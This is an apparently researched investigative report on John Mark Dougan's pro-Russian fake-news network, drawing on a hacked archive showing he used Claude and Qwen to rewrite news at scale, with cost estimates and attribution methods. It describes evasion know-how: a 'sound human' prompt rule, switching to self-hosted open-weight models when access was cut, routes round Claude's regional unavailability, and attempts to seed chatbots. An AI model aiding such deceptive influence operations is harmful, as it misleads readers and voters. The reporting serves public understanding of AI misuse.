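# John Mark Dougan's use of Claude and Qwen for pro-Russian propaganda

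## Who Dougan is and how his network worked before the leak

John Mark Dougan is a former US marine and Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow and runs fake news websites that carry pro-Russian stories. Many of the sites pose as local American newspapers. On 10 November 2026 hackers published an archive of files from his computers. The hackers were a pro-Ukrainian group calling itself BORSCHT, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which retells a column by Justin Ling of the Toronto Star. The files showed that Dougan used Anthropic's Claude, an American AI system, and Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese one, to produce articles for American readers. One set of instructions listed an output of 43,000 articles a month for about $23,000. Ling also found a control panel from which Dougan had published more than 20,000 articles on 45 sites.

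Before the leak, Dougan was well known to people who study Russian propaganda. Several research groups had followed his sites since August 2023 and knew a good deal about how the sites worked, but less about who paid for them.

### From Palm Beach to Moscow

Dougan spent four years in the Marine Corps, then worked as a police officer, first in the small town of Mangonia Park, Florida, and from 2005 to 2009 at the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, where he repeatedly clashed with his superiors. He later attacked the elected sheriff on a website called PBSOTalk. Some of his methods from those years resemble the ones he used later. He emailed voters in the name of a county commissioner, posed as a New York heiress called Jessica to get an adviser to the sheriff's office to talk, and published confidential material as "BadVolf", a fictitious Russian tech worker. Dougan confirmed all of this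 in writing to The New York Times for *Once a Sheriff's Deputy in Florida, Now a Source of Disinformation* (2024).

In February 2016 PBSOTalk published confidential information about thousands of police officers, federal agents and judges. The FBI and local police searched Dougan's home the next month. He went to Canada, then flew to Moscow and received asylum. Florida prosecutors charged him with 21 felonies for extortion and wiretapping, in 2017 according to the newspaper and in 2018 according to McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi (2024) writes in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* that Dougan had already visited Moscow in 2013 and had his photograph taken with Pavel Borodin, a Kremlin official. Dougan says they talked about selling telephone systems.

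In Russia he presented himself as an independent journalist. In December 2021 he posted a video alleging that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Russian officials cited it when they justified the invasion two months later. NewsGuard then found that films on his YouTube channel were identical to films that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had posted before YouTube banned RT. It also found that RT had paid for the films. YouTube took most of them down. He became a Russian citizen in 2023.

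Dougan denied throughout that he worked for the Russian state. He told Sadeghi he had nothing to do with DC Weekly, a supposed Washington news site full of Russian talking points, and he told The New York Times that he made his living selling security devices and took no money from any Russian authority. His denials were sometimes half-hearted. When the newspaper reported on the sites in March 2024, DC Weekly ran a long reply under the byline Jessica Devlin ("I'm not a shadowy foreign actor"). The reply invited press inquiries at an email address belonging to Dougan's security firm, Falcon Eye Tech, and Dougan answered two days later. A friend of twenty years said Dougan had told him in January that he had built the sites, but the friend also warned that Dougan makes things up.

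Technical records link Dougan to DC Weekly independently of anyone's testimony. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who study online propaganda at Clemson University, traced the site's registration and hosting in *Infektion's Evolution* (2023). They found that when DC Weekly relaunched in April 2021, it shared an internet address with Dougan's personal website, PBSOTalk, two sites selling his books, and Falcon Eye Tech. An early ownership record for the domain listed a "Mark Dugan". DC Weekly and Falcon Eye Tech also shared a security certificate, the file that lets a browser open an encrypted connection to a site. This is good evidence that Dougan ran DC Weekly, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the Russian government backed him.

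In October 2024, Catherine Belton of The Washington Post reported on Russian documents that a European intelligence service had obtained. Dissent (2024) reproduces the opening of her report in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*. The documents showed that an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, gave Dougan money. They also described him as working directly with the agency on faked videos and false stories against Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for president. The report was the strongest public evidence against his denials up to that point, but outsiders could not examine the documents and had to trust an unnamed intelligence service and the newspaper's reading of them.

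Dougan's private reaction to the article became known only through the archive. "God damn, but I love that photo," he wrote about the article, according to *Johnny on the spot*, Lyndell's (2026) investigation for the Russian outlet The Insider. He sent the article to all his friends, became convinced that one of them had leaked the information to American reporters, and considered suing. His suspicion of a leak suggests that the story was not invented.

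### The Center, the GRU and two names for overlapping things

Dougan's money came through the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank led by Valery Korovin, who is close to the ultranationalist writer Alexander Dugin. The Center is connected to the GRU through a man whom Lyndell calls Yuri Khoroshenky and other reporters call Khoroshevsky. Lyndell identifies him as an officer of the GRU's Unit 29155, which carries out sabotage and political influence operations, and says he worked under cover as a deputy director of the Center. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*, an article for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, only cites earlier media reports that he belongs to the unit. Lyndell and Hock both had access to the archive, which contains payment records that Khoroshevsky sent Dougan for the websites.

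A military intelligence service backed a think tank that paid Dougan, an American who built websites. Sadeghi told the news agency AFP that Western fugitives like Dougan help the Kremlin hide its role and avoid detection, according to Raw Story's *After U.S. election, Kremlin propagandist sets sights on German vote*.

"Storm-1516" and "CopyCop" refer to different things, though writers often use the names interchangeably. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for an influence operation, an organised effort to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it, that stages videos and invents scandals about Ukrainian and Western politicians. CopyCop is the name that Recorded Future, a company that tracks hackers and propaganda networks, gave to a set of websites. In its first report on them, Recorded Future (2024) described fake outlets in English and French with strong technical ties to DC Weekly.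 A year later, Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that Dougan ran the sites with support from the Center and the GRU, and counted more than 300 new ones since January.

Storm-1516 and Dougan's network overlap when a Storm-1516 fabrication appears on one of his sites. Most of what the sites publish is rewritten ordinary news, with an occasional made-to-order fabrication. Storm-1516 also operates well beyond the sites, relying on people to act in its videos and accounts to spread its stories. It may take direction from more than one body in Moscow. Documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Russian propaganda contractor, point to coordination between Storm-1516 and Russia's Presidential Administration, according to gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*.

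Sources differ on how much of the campaign was Dougan's work. Hock reports that he has a reputation as its "architect". Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT—it's run by a Florida ex-cop* (2025) credits him with directing it only "in part", despite the headline. The second description fits the evidence better, because hosting records are enough to link Dougan to the websites, but no comparable evidence shows that he invented the scandals or cast the videos.

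### The first lady and the Cartier receipt

The best-documented Storm-1516 story dates from the autumn of 2023. Linvill and Warren followed it almost hour by hour. They describe the process as narrative laundering, in which a false claim passes through a series of outlets until its origin is hidden.

A fabricated story claimed that Olena Zelenska spent $1.1 million at a Cartier jewellery shop while her husband, President Volodymyr Zelensky, was in New York to address the United Nations. Readers inferred on their own that Western aid might have paid for it. The claim was improbable because Zelenska was on a very public visit with the press in attendance.

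On 30 September a YouTube account that had never posted anything else posted a video of a woman who said she had been an intern at the Cartier shop. She said Zelenska had lost her temper and had her fired, but that she had kept a copy of the receipt. She held it up just long enough for viewers to take a clear screenshot. A week later the Italian news site Open showed that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier.

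A video from an unknown account is a weak source, so the next step was to get the story into a newspaper. On 2 October NetAfrique, a French-language site in Burkina Faso, published an article about the video. At least four other African sites followed within hours, all of them linking to the video and offering no other evidence. The Nation, in Nigeria, listed its version among "sponsored content", which strongly suggests that somebody had planted it. Readers who followed a social media link to the article would not have seen that label.

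On 3 October an X account named Woke Martin began pasting the Nigerian article into replies to right-leaning influencers. The account had not posted until that week, and its 306 followers were all empty accounts. It posted about the story nearly a dozen times that day, which seems to have worked. The next day one of its targets, an account called Lord Bebo, shared the story in a thread that drew nearly 750,000 views. Over 4 and 5 October more than three dozen Russian outlets, including RT, also ran the story and named The Nation as the source, so a story made for Russian purposes could enter the Russian press as foreign news.

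When the campaign could not get a credible Western publication to repeat its claims, it used its own site, DC Weekly, which posed as an American newspaper. This gave the story an apparently American source, which African and Russian outlets could not provide. The DC Weekly article carried the byline of Jessica Devlin, "Senior Political Correspondent", whose portrait was a photograph of a real, unconnected author. None of the site's seventeen listed writers appeared to be genuine. Linvill and Warren could find no other outlet with an apparently American audience that ran the story, and they concluded that DC Weekly existed to provide an American source.

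Real people then took over spreading the story. On X alone, users shared it in English well over 20,000 times, with several thousand more posts in other languages, mainly French, Russian and Polish. It spread mostly among people already inclined to believe it. By 5 October, Western news organisations were publishing fact-checks.

Later stories took a shorter route. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) republished a CORRECTIV investigation of a staged video about Harris. The campaign attributed the video to a nonexistent San Francisco news outlet, and influencers on X and Telegram spread the article. Another fabricated story, published on a counterfeit of the San Francisco Chronicle, accused Zelensky of smuggling 300 kilograms of cocaine out of Argentina. In 2023 the American site had come in after the African ones. By 2024 Dougan's sites could be the first to present a story as news,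 which made them more valuable to the campaign and meant it needed many more of them.

### Why the sites needed AI

Each of Dougan's sites needed a steady supply of ordinary news around the occasional invented story, because a news site with only one article looks fake. Paying people to write that news would have been slow and expensive. In 2016, Russia used an office building full of paid commenters in St Petersburg to deceive Americans online. The New York Times found that in 2024 Dougan was doing much the same job largely by himself, from an apartment crowded with servers. After Recorded Future published its first report on him that May, 103 new sites appeared in two days.

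Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made this possible. Developers train a model on an enormous amount of text until it can plausibly continue almost any passage, which lets it write, summarise, translate or rewrite on request. The request, called a prompt, is a set of written instructions. Someone running a fake newspaper can write one prompt that sets the slant, tone and length, and a short program can then send it to the model repeatedly, each time with a different news article attached. Nobody has to read the results before they go online. According to Raw Story, one of the rules Dougan gave his tools was that the text should sound human.

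A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its maker or a cloud company, and customers send it prompts over the internet. The company can record these prompts and close accounts that break its rules. The maker of an open-weight model has published its weights, the large files of numbers that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can download these files, run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing certain requests. The maker then has no record of the model's use and cannot switch it off.

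In 2024 Dougan's sites relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT, a hosted service, and that spring they began to have trouble getting access to Western AI systems. According to the Washington Post's documents, the GRU officer then made some of his payments because Dougan needed his own AI generator. OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) records that by September 2025 the network was running altered versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own machines. Claude is a hosted model, but Alibaba both publishes the weights of many Qwen models and sells access to Qwen on its own computers, so Dougan's use of Qwen does not show whether anyone could have cut him off.

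## The hacked archive and how far it can be trusted

Almost everything the public knows about Dougan's use of Claude and Qwen comes from the archive. Anonymous people stole the files and decided which ones to release, apparently for political reasons. Journalists have confirmed parts of the archive, but Dougan denies that it is genuine.

### How the files came out

The hackers released the archive on 10 November 2026. The Insider, whose Russian journalists work in exile, and CORRECTIV had already seen it. The Insider published its investigation the same day, and CORRECTIV followed the next morning. CORRECTIV got access from a person who asked to stay anonymous, as Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front"), the long German account written with Hock. This person may or may not have been one of the hackers.

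Outsiders cannot confirm who is behind the name BORSCHT. Voxpot's *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy* ("Money from Beijing, an administrator from Moscow"), a Czech investigation that appeared two days after the leak, describes the group's members only as hackers who wish to remain anonymous. Hackers have lied about their identities before. In 2016 someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 used a blog to publish documents stolen from the Democratic Party and claimed to be a Romanian working alone; US prosecutors later charged GRU officers with running the persona. According to Lyndell, Dougan has also claimed to be Guccifer 2.0.

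CORRECTIV received the files as a reconstruction of Dougan's computer desktop, not a plain copy of his drives. The reconstruction contains conversations from several messaging services, emails, documents, photographs and browser data. The tens of thousands of private messages date from at least 2021 to June 2026. The anonymous source told CORRECTIV that the collection was incomplete.

It also includes what Bernhard calls a simulation of the program Dougan wrote to mass-produce articles with AI. Article counts taken from the simulation are reliable only if its builders copied the underlying data faithfully, which is a reason for some care with the counts even if the messages around them are real.

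### What the checks can and cannot rule out

CORRECTIV checked a sample of the files and compared them with other data where it could. One person whose email appears in the archive confirmed sending it to Dougan.

These checks cover very little of a collection this large. Suppose the archive held 20,000 messages and a forger had written ten of them. A reporter who checked 200 messages at random would have slightly less than a one in ten chance of picking any of the forgeries, and would then still have to recognise it. In practice, journalists tend to look hardest at the messages they plan to report, which improves the odds of catching a forgery before it is published.

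Ling's evidence is stronger. He found his own private conversations with Dougan in the files, hundreds of messages going back more than three years. Someone inventing the archive from scratch would have needed access to one side of that correspondence. This all but rules out a wholly invented archive, but a few false messages could still be mixed in with thousands of real ones.

The Munk School's *Tainted Leaks* describes an earlier case in which hackers stole documents from David Satter, a prominent journalist and critic of Russia, tampered with them, and then leaked them for propaganda. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, called the technique "tainted leaks". One of the alterations it identified made reporting look like a secret influence operation. Those hackers had links to Russia, but the technique works just as well against Russia's supporters. Confirming that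 a handful of emails are genuine would not expose the tampering.

A better test is to compare the archive with the documents behind Belton's 2024 report for The Washington Post. There are more than 150 of them, mostly from March 2021 to August 2024, and they came from a European intelligence service. They match the archive on the main points: Dougan was working with the Center by 2021, and the same GRU officer was handling payments in 2022. Some record exchanges between that officer and Korovin, so they probably did not all come from Dougan's computer. But the Post published these details two years before the leak, so a forger could have made the files fit. Ling's private messages are harder to explain this way.

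The hackers also seem to have held material back. In Voxpot's interview *Máme toho o Česku víc* ("We have more on Czechia"), published on 7 December, they hinted that they knew far more about Dougan's Czech connections than they had released. They said they would not answer most of Voxpot's long list of questions, and called the archive a "mirror" of one man, accurate about both his faults and what is good in him. They said they did not want to hurt him, only to show who he is.

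This is unlikely to be their whole motive, since they published a man's private messages in the middle of a war. A pro-Ukrainian group has reason to release whatever embarrasses Dougan and Moscow and to leave out anything that might embarrass Kyiv. It has less reason to forge files, because one proven forgery would let Dougan dismiss everything else, and the real files were apparently damaging enough. The archive is therefore more likely to omit real files than to include fake ones, so a receipt or written request in it is better evidence than the absence of one. For example, the proofs of payment that CORRECTIV describes date from 2022 and 2023, but this doesn't mean that the payments stopped in 2023.

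The archive's portrayal of Dougan is also weak evidence that the correspondence is real. A forger who wanted to expose a Russian mastermind would have had little reason to make him complain about his internet connection, but one who wanted to ridicule him might have.

Dougan's denial, which Voxpot reports, resembles his answer to the earlier documents. In 2024 he told the Post that those documents must have been fabricated, that he did not know Korovin or the GRU officer, and that "no one sends me money for anything". Responding to the same documents, not the archive, Korovin dismissed most of the claims as "absurd and ridiculous", and Dugin called any suggestion of a link with the GRU completely unjustified. The officer did not respond. Dougan spoke warmly to the Post about Dugin's daughter, Darya Dugina, who had reported with him from Mariupol in 2022. Bernhard writes that she had worked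 at Korovin's Center, which makes it harder to believe that Dougan had never come across Korovin.

### Who paid and who gave instructions

Two European security officials told the Post that the GRU officer's real name is Yuri Khoroshenky and that he works under the cover name Khoroshevsky, which appears in the Post's documents. This report uses Khoroshenky.

According to Hock, the payment records that Khoroshenky sent Dougan for the websites date from 2022 and 2023. CORRECTIV concluded from the data that the Center financed the work. The receipts connect Khoroshenky to the sites' bills, but they alone do not show whether the money originally came from the Center, the GRU or somebody else. The evidence that Khoroshenky belongs to the GRU comes from outside the archive, from the two officials and earlier press reports.

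According to the Post's documents, Khoroshenky also began paying money directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account in April 2022, and the two men met frequently with Korovin. Dougan pressed Korovin to fund a new server so that he could have his own AI generator, and the server was running by the summer of 2024.

There is also direct evidence that Khoroshenky gave Dougan instructions. On 19 May 2022 he sent Dougan two links about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia and asked him to post both on his Telegram channel. Dougan did so at once. Lyndell writes that Khoroshenky's unit had been promoting the conspiracy theory about these laboratories since 2018. The exchange is useful partly because Dougan's posts were public, so the private request can in principle be compared with them.

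According to the Post's documents, Khoroshenky also sent Korovin tasks for Dougan and several other foreign reporters in Moscow. He once demanded that they publish "within one hour" reports that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and promised everyone bonuses. Korovin had been looking for this kind of work since at least June 2019, when he wrote to Russia's Ministry of Defence proposing that his Center organise "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory".

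These examples show a military intelligence officer choosing particular stories and setting deadlines for them. But they concern Telegram posts and war reports, so they are weak evidence that the GRU also dictated the ordinary AI-written articles on Dougan's sites. Khoroshenky could have paid for the sites, asked for a story when he needed one, and left the rest to Dougan.

The relationship also involved favours. Lyndell describes Dougan as "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU", which suggests that he converted money for its officers. If so, some payments between him and the officers may have been unrelated to propaganda, and a transfer in the archive can be counted as payment for the websites only if its purpose is stated.

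Dougan also had a contact at the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. On 12 June 2026 the office of Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released slides that it said documented American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. The next day Dougan wrote to the contact, "You see Tulsi Gabbard confirmed my biolabs findings?" The message appears in Raw Story's *Hacked chats show Kremlin-linked defector bragging Gabbard 'confirmed' his biolabs claims* (2026), which summarises The Insider's reporting. According to Raw Story's account of Ling's column, Dougan recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler the same month but got the date wrong.

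The Insider identified the recipient of the June message as an FSB handler, so this claim depends on the outlet's research as well as on the files. Lyndell goes further than the message and calls Dougan an FSB informant who carried out tasks for the service. The message and the video show that Dougan was eager to impress his contact, but they don't show an order or a payment. The case for FSB direction is weaker than the case for GRU direction, which a second set of documents supports.

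The European Union had reached a similar view before the leak. It sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025 on the grounds that he received Russian support and instructions to influence elections, according to *CORRECTIV* (2026), a note on the CORRECTIV story by the German fact-checking site Faktenfackel.

### The architect and the supplicant

The two newsrooms that saw the archive first describe Dougan differently. CORRECTIV presents him as the reputed architect of one of Russia's most effective disinformation campaigns and a member of a team that met every few weeks in Korovin's Moscow office. Lyndell describes a broke and largely forgotten man who received "virtually no money" for his work and kept offering his services to security officials tired of hearing from him. The Russian original, *Неуловимый Джо* ("Elusive Joe"; Lyndell, 2026), is harsher. According to its subtitle, the Russian intelligence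 services used and abandoned him, and its title comes from a Russian joke about a cowboy whom nobody can catch because nobody wants him.

Both descriptions can be true, because a campaign's reach is little indication of what the person running its websites is paid. CORRECTIV's longer story also covers Dougan's disappointment with Russia and his quarrels with his superiors, which go back several years. In the first weeks of the full-scale invasion, Dougan wanted to train Russian troops, but Korovin told him that he would do more for victory by promoting his biolabs report, according to the Post's documents. While Dougan waited for Russian citizenship, he grew so frustrated that he said he was about to seek help from the Chinese embassy.

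By March 2026 Dougan's anger had turned on the Russian government. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, had begun blocking Telegram and tightened restrictions on VPNs, which people use to get around such blocks. After this, Dougan told friends in Moscow that he would start a campaign against the "Nazis" running the regulator. Korovin tried to calm him down, writing that it was pointless to come to Russia just to end up in prison, since he could have done that in America. Dougan also threatened to move to Belarus, and Voxpot quotes him as saying he had had enough of Russia.

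Korovin and Khoroshenky had supported Dougan's application for citizenship while pointing out, according to the Post's documents, that he had few other options because he was wanted in the United States. His lack of leverage may help explain why he kept working for people he complained about, even though, according to Lyndell, they paid him badly.

The evidence about Dougan's finances is mixed. In July 2022 he needed to show 165,000 roubles, just under $2,000, in a bank account to get a residence permit, and a friend sent him 70,000 of it. Khoroshenky had been paying into Dougan's account since April, so these early payments were probably small or went straight to running costs. Four years later Dougan put up Czech visitors in a house with six bedrooms, a Russian bath and a home cinema. This suggests he was not poor, though he may not have paid for the house himself.

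Dougan had also been managing a pro-Chinese Czech website and four related ones since February 2026. He moved them to new servers and set up automatic translation into eight languages. Voxpot concludes from the leaked messages that Chinese money paid for running these sites, with a Chinese state media group as the main customer and the Chinese embassy in Prague buying advertising. It is unclear how much of this money reached Dougan.

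"Virtually no money" may therefore be an exaggeration, but the archive is too incomplete to show what he earned. The figure of about $23,000 a month in one of his prompts is more than ten times the sum he once needed for the migration office, part of which he had to borrow. If the figure reflects real spending, somebody else probably paid.

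## What the files show about Claude, Qwen and the cost of an article

Dougan wrote the software behind his sites himself. According to Bernhard, he had been barely making a living as an IT consultant in Moscow, and in 2021 the Center wanted him to look after the website and video streams of a foundation it was planning. Bernhard calls Dougan's article-writing program the heart of the whole campaign.

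### The program and its dashboard

The program took existing text, mostly ordinary news from other outlets, had a language model rewrite it, and published the result on the sites. Dougan oversaw the process from the control panel that Ling found, which covered all 45 sites.

With a shared control screen, one person can run 45 newspapers without logging in to each website and keeping track of what it has published. Adding another newspaper takes little more than a domain name, a design and a new entry in a list, and the program can fill the new site with articles the same day. Similar automation probably explains how 103 sites appeared within two days in May 2024.

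Automation also makes article counts hard to interpret. A program can send the same news report to the model 45 times and get back 45 differently worded articles, one for each site. Dougan's 20,000 articles could therefore come from as few as about 440 original reports, if he always did this, or as many as 20,000, if he never did. The actual number is unclear, so the total is better evidence of how much text he published than of how many stories he covered.

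Ling's column quotes one of the style rules, which Raw Story repeats: "Write so it reads like a real person wrote it, not a machine." The rule helps a site that poses as a local newspaper with its own reporters to maintain the pretence, but it is weak evidence of deceit by itself because many legitimate businesses give chatbots the same instruction. It may not have worked very well, since a model told to sound human still tends to use its usual phrases.

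### Which model did which job

It is unclear how Dougan divided the work between Claude and Qwen, which versions he used, or when he started using each. His private messages run to June 2026, and in September 2025 the network was still using altered copies of Llama 3. Claude and Qwen may have replaced Llama or been used alongside it.

Claude was an odd choice for Dougan because a hosted American model exposed him to the same access problems that had made him want his own AI server in 2024. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so he must have hidden his location or used a foreign account or a reseller.

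Dougan most likely used Claude for its quality. By 2026 it wrote much better prose than Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024, and followed long lists of instructions more reliably. Claude is also good at programming, so Dougan may have used it to build or repair the program as well as to write articles.

Dougan would not have needed to get around Claude's safeguards for most of the rewriting. Many honest customers ask for a news report to be rewritten in a livelier or more conservative voice, and Claude could not tell from such a request that the result would appear in a fake newspaper. Claude is more likely to refuse a request to present an invented crime as fact. But fabrications were a small part of what the sites published, and Dougan could have written those himself or given them to an altered open-weight model. It is unclear whether he did either, or whether he ever had to get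 around a refusal from Claude.

Anthropic could have interrupted the sites by closing Dougan's accounts if Claude wrote most of the articles, but this would have made little difference if most came from a copy of Qwen on his own server. Even if Claude wrote most of them, the interruption might have been short. Language models all take in text and return text, so a programmer can usually replace one with another in an afternoon, although the new model may write worse or need different instructions.

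### One article a minute

The figures of 43,000 articles and $23,000 a month come from a prompt, where a user can write any numbers, so they are weaker evidence than an invoice from Anthropic or a count of published articles.

The reliability of the figures depends on why Dougan included them. A model doesn't need the monthly total or bill to rewrite a single news report, so the prompt may have concerned the system as a whole. If he wanted help cutting costs, he had good reason to give accurate figures, but if he wanted help with a funding proposal, he had a reason to inflate the output, the cost or both. He may also have pasted in an earlier estimate from a chatbot, in which case the figures might have had little to do with his actual spending.

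Taken at face value, the figures work out to about 53 cents an article and $276,000 a year, for about 1,430 articles a day. Spread evenly over the 45 sites on the dashboard, that is about 32 articles per site per day, more than many small local newspapers publish.

The figure of 43,000 articles a month is also almost exactly one article a minute, since a 30-day month has 43,200 minutes. This may be a coincidence, but programmers often schedule repeated jobs by the minute, and someone who set a program to produce one article every minute could have calculated the monthly total from that. The figure would then be the program's maximum output. Actual output would be lower whenever the server failed, an account ran out of credit or there was no suitable news to rewrite.

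Fifty-three cents an article may be a high price for machine-written text, but human writers would cost far more. Suppose one person could rewrite eight articles a day and worked 22 days a month. Dougan would then need about 244 writers, and $23,000 would pay each of them $94 a month, far below Russia's minimum wage.

Dougan could not have checked the articles at this rate either. Skimming each for 30 seconds would take twelve hours a day, every day of the month. If the program ran at this speed, nearly everything went online unread, including any mistakes the model made and any articles that did not take the pro-Russian line he wanted.

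### What a model charges for one article

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They charge more for the tokens a model writes than for the tokens it reads. A typical rewrite might take 2,000 tokens of input, or about 1,500 words, which is enough for the instructions and a news report. The output might be 1,300 tokens, an article of slightly under 1,000 words.

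At $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output, the calculation is:

2,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 + 1,300 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.006 + $0.0195 = $0.0255

So the model's fee is about 2.6 cents an article, or $1,100 for 43,000 articles. This is less than 5% of the $23,000.

Those are the prices of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, at the end of 2025. Dougan may have used a cheaper or more expensive model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic's more powerful Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one case, which was unrelated to propaganda. The three older families are therefore a sensible range to price, although this evidence doesn't identify the model Dougan used. The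 table uses list prices from the end of 2025 and the same article length throughout.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Fee per article | Fee for 43,000 articles | Share of $23,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | 0.9 cents | $370 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $3 / $15 | 2.6 cents | $1,100 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5 / $25 | 4.3 cents | $1,830 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 / $75 | 12.8 cents | $5,480 | 24% |

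The result doesn't depend much on the assumed length. Doubling both the input and the output would double Sonnet's fee, but only to about $2,200 a month. Sonnet would have to write about 26,000 words per article to reach 53 cents in a single pass. Long style rules would not explain the cost either, because adding 700 tokens of rules to every request would cost about $90 a month.

Qwen could have been cheaper still. One 1,300-token article every minute averages 22 tokens a second, and a single good graphics card can run a mid-sized open-weight model at that speed. If Dougan already had a suitable server, his main extra cost would have been electricity, probably tens of dollars a month. If he paid Alibaba to run Qwen, the bill would have depended on the version he used.

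### Where the rest of the money could have gone

It is unclear whether the $23,000 covers only AI fees. If it does, the program must have done far more work on each article than one rewrite, which is possible. A more elaborate program might read ten candidate stories before choosing one, which would cost about 4.5 cents at Sonnet's prices if each story had 1,500 tokens. Many recent models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and companies bill for it as output, so 3,000 tokens of reasoning would add 4.5 cents. Writing the article and revising it once would cost about 5 cents in total, and an AI-generated picture might cost 4 cents.

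This comes to about 18 cents an article, or $7,800 a month, a third of the claimed total of $23,000. The same process would cost about $11,800 with Opus 4.5 and about $32,000 with the older Opus 4.1. AI fees alone could therefore account for the total only if Dougan put his articles through several stages and used one of the most expensive models available. That seems unlikely, because the articles were filler for fake newspapers and he was short of money.

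Automatically translating every article into eight languages, as Dougan arranged for the Czech sites he managed, would add about 22 cents per article, or $9,300 a month. But American readers have no use for those translations, and the program might already count them among the 43,000 articles.

The $23,000 may include other costs. The payment records Hock describes show that the websites already cost money in 2022 and 2023, before Dougan had his own AI server. The article doesn't give the amounts, but ordinary web hosting is cheap. Even 300 domain names at $12 a year would cost only $300 a month, and many small sites can share one server. Wages could much more easily account for the rest, and so could payments to the influencers who, according to Hock, help spread the campaign's stories. In that case, $23,000 would be something like the budget of a whole operation, and dividing it by the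 number of articles would be a poor way to estimate the price of AI text.

Dougan could also have rented hardware to run Qwen or another open-weight model. Spread over a month, $23,000 is about $32 an hour, which is within the range cloud companies have charged for a machine with eight high-end AI chips. But such a machine can produce many times more text than one article a minute requires, so he would have been paying for a lot of idle capacity.

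A reseller's markup is a less convincing explanation. Someone in Moscow who buys access to Claude through a reseller will probably pay more than the list price, but the reseller would have to charge about 21 times Sonnet's list price to raise the bill from $1,100 to $23,000. Dougan could have switched to a cheaper model long before the markup got that high.

The simplest explanation may be that $23,000 was a poor estimate. Someone who ran a few test articles through an expensive model, noted a cost of around 53 cents each and multiplied that by the number of minutes in a month would arrive at almost exactly these figures without ever having spent the money. This would fit with what Lyndell writes about Dougan's poverty. But there is no direct evidence that the figure was an estimate, and a sponsor could have paid a real bill of this size.

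### Why the dashboard shows fewer articles

At the claimed rate of 43,000 articles a month, Dougan would have passed 20,000 in two weeks. The dashboard total is "more than 20,000", which could cover somewhat more than two weeks at that rate but is unlikely to cover several months. Either the dashboard covers a short period or only some of his output, or he never kept up the claimed rate.

The period could be short if Dougan had only just started using this dashboard when the files end, or had reset it. The articles' publication dates would show how long it was. If they span six months, the average was about 110 articles a day, or two or three per site. If they span a year, it was about 55 a day, or little more than one per site. Either rate is far below 32 per site but would still make a fake local newspaper look active.

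The dashboard may also have covered only some of the sites. Recorded Future counted more than 300 new sites in the first part of 2025. Spread over 300 sites, 43,000 articles a month is fewer than five per site per day, a believable rate for a small newspaper. The 45 sites on the dashboard would then receive about 6,450 articles a month and reach 20,000 in just over three months. This is the best way to reconcile the two figures without assuming that Dougan exaggerated, but it requires most of the 300 sites to have still been running and getting articles from the same program. Dougan would also have had to manage the other 255 sites from somewhere else, which would have made the dashboard much less useful.

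Dougan may have been counting articles that the program wrote but never published. A program that keeps the best of several versions, or discards drafts on subjects it has already covered, will write more than it publishes. But to explain the whole difference over six months, the program would have to discard about 12 of every 13 articles. That is a lot of waste for someone with little money, although it would help explain why each published article cost so much.

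He may have been boasting. A prompt can contain text that the user means to show to somebody else, and Dougan often tried to sell his services to Russian officials. A large output would also have appealed to a sponsor who hoped to influence chatbots, since text can reach a chatbot even if no human reads it. According to Raw Story, NewsGuard found evidence in the files that Dougan was trying to influence chatbots.

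A projection or a target fits the evidence better than a record of normal output. It would explain the rate of one article a minute, the cost so far above the likely model fees, and the dashboard total, which a program running at that rate would have passed in two weeks. It is also possible that Dougan ran a much larger network with several dashboards. The figure of 20,000 is the better guide to what he published. Although it comes from a reconstruction of his program, it is a count of articles and doesn't depend on what he told a model.

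His actual costs may have been correspondingly small. 20,000 articles would have cost about $10,700 at 53 cents each, but only about $510 at Sonnet's prices with one rewrite per article. If Dougan really spent $23,000 a month, somebody more careful could fill the same 45 sites for a small fraction of that.

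## What outside researchers found on the websites

Before the leak, researchers worked from the articles and the public records that any website leaves behind, because they could not see Dougan's prompts, bills or control panel. They linked hundreds of sites to each other, and many of them to Dougan, but had only a rough idea of which language models he used.

### How websites reveal a common owner

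Anyone who puts a newspaper online has to register a domain name and rent a server. The registration record includes a date and sometimes an email address. The server has a numeric internet address, and specialist search engines list the sites at each address. An owner can hide the address behind Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors, but one unprotected site or an old record may reveal it.

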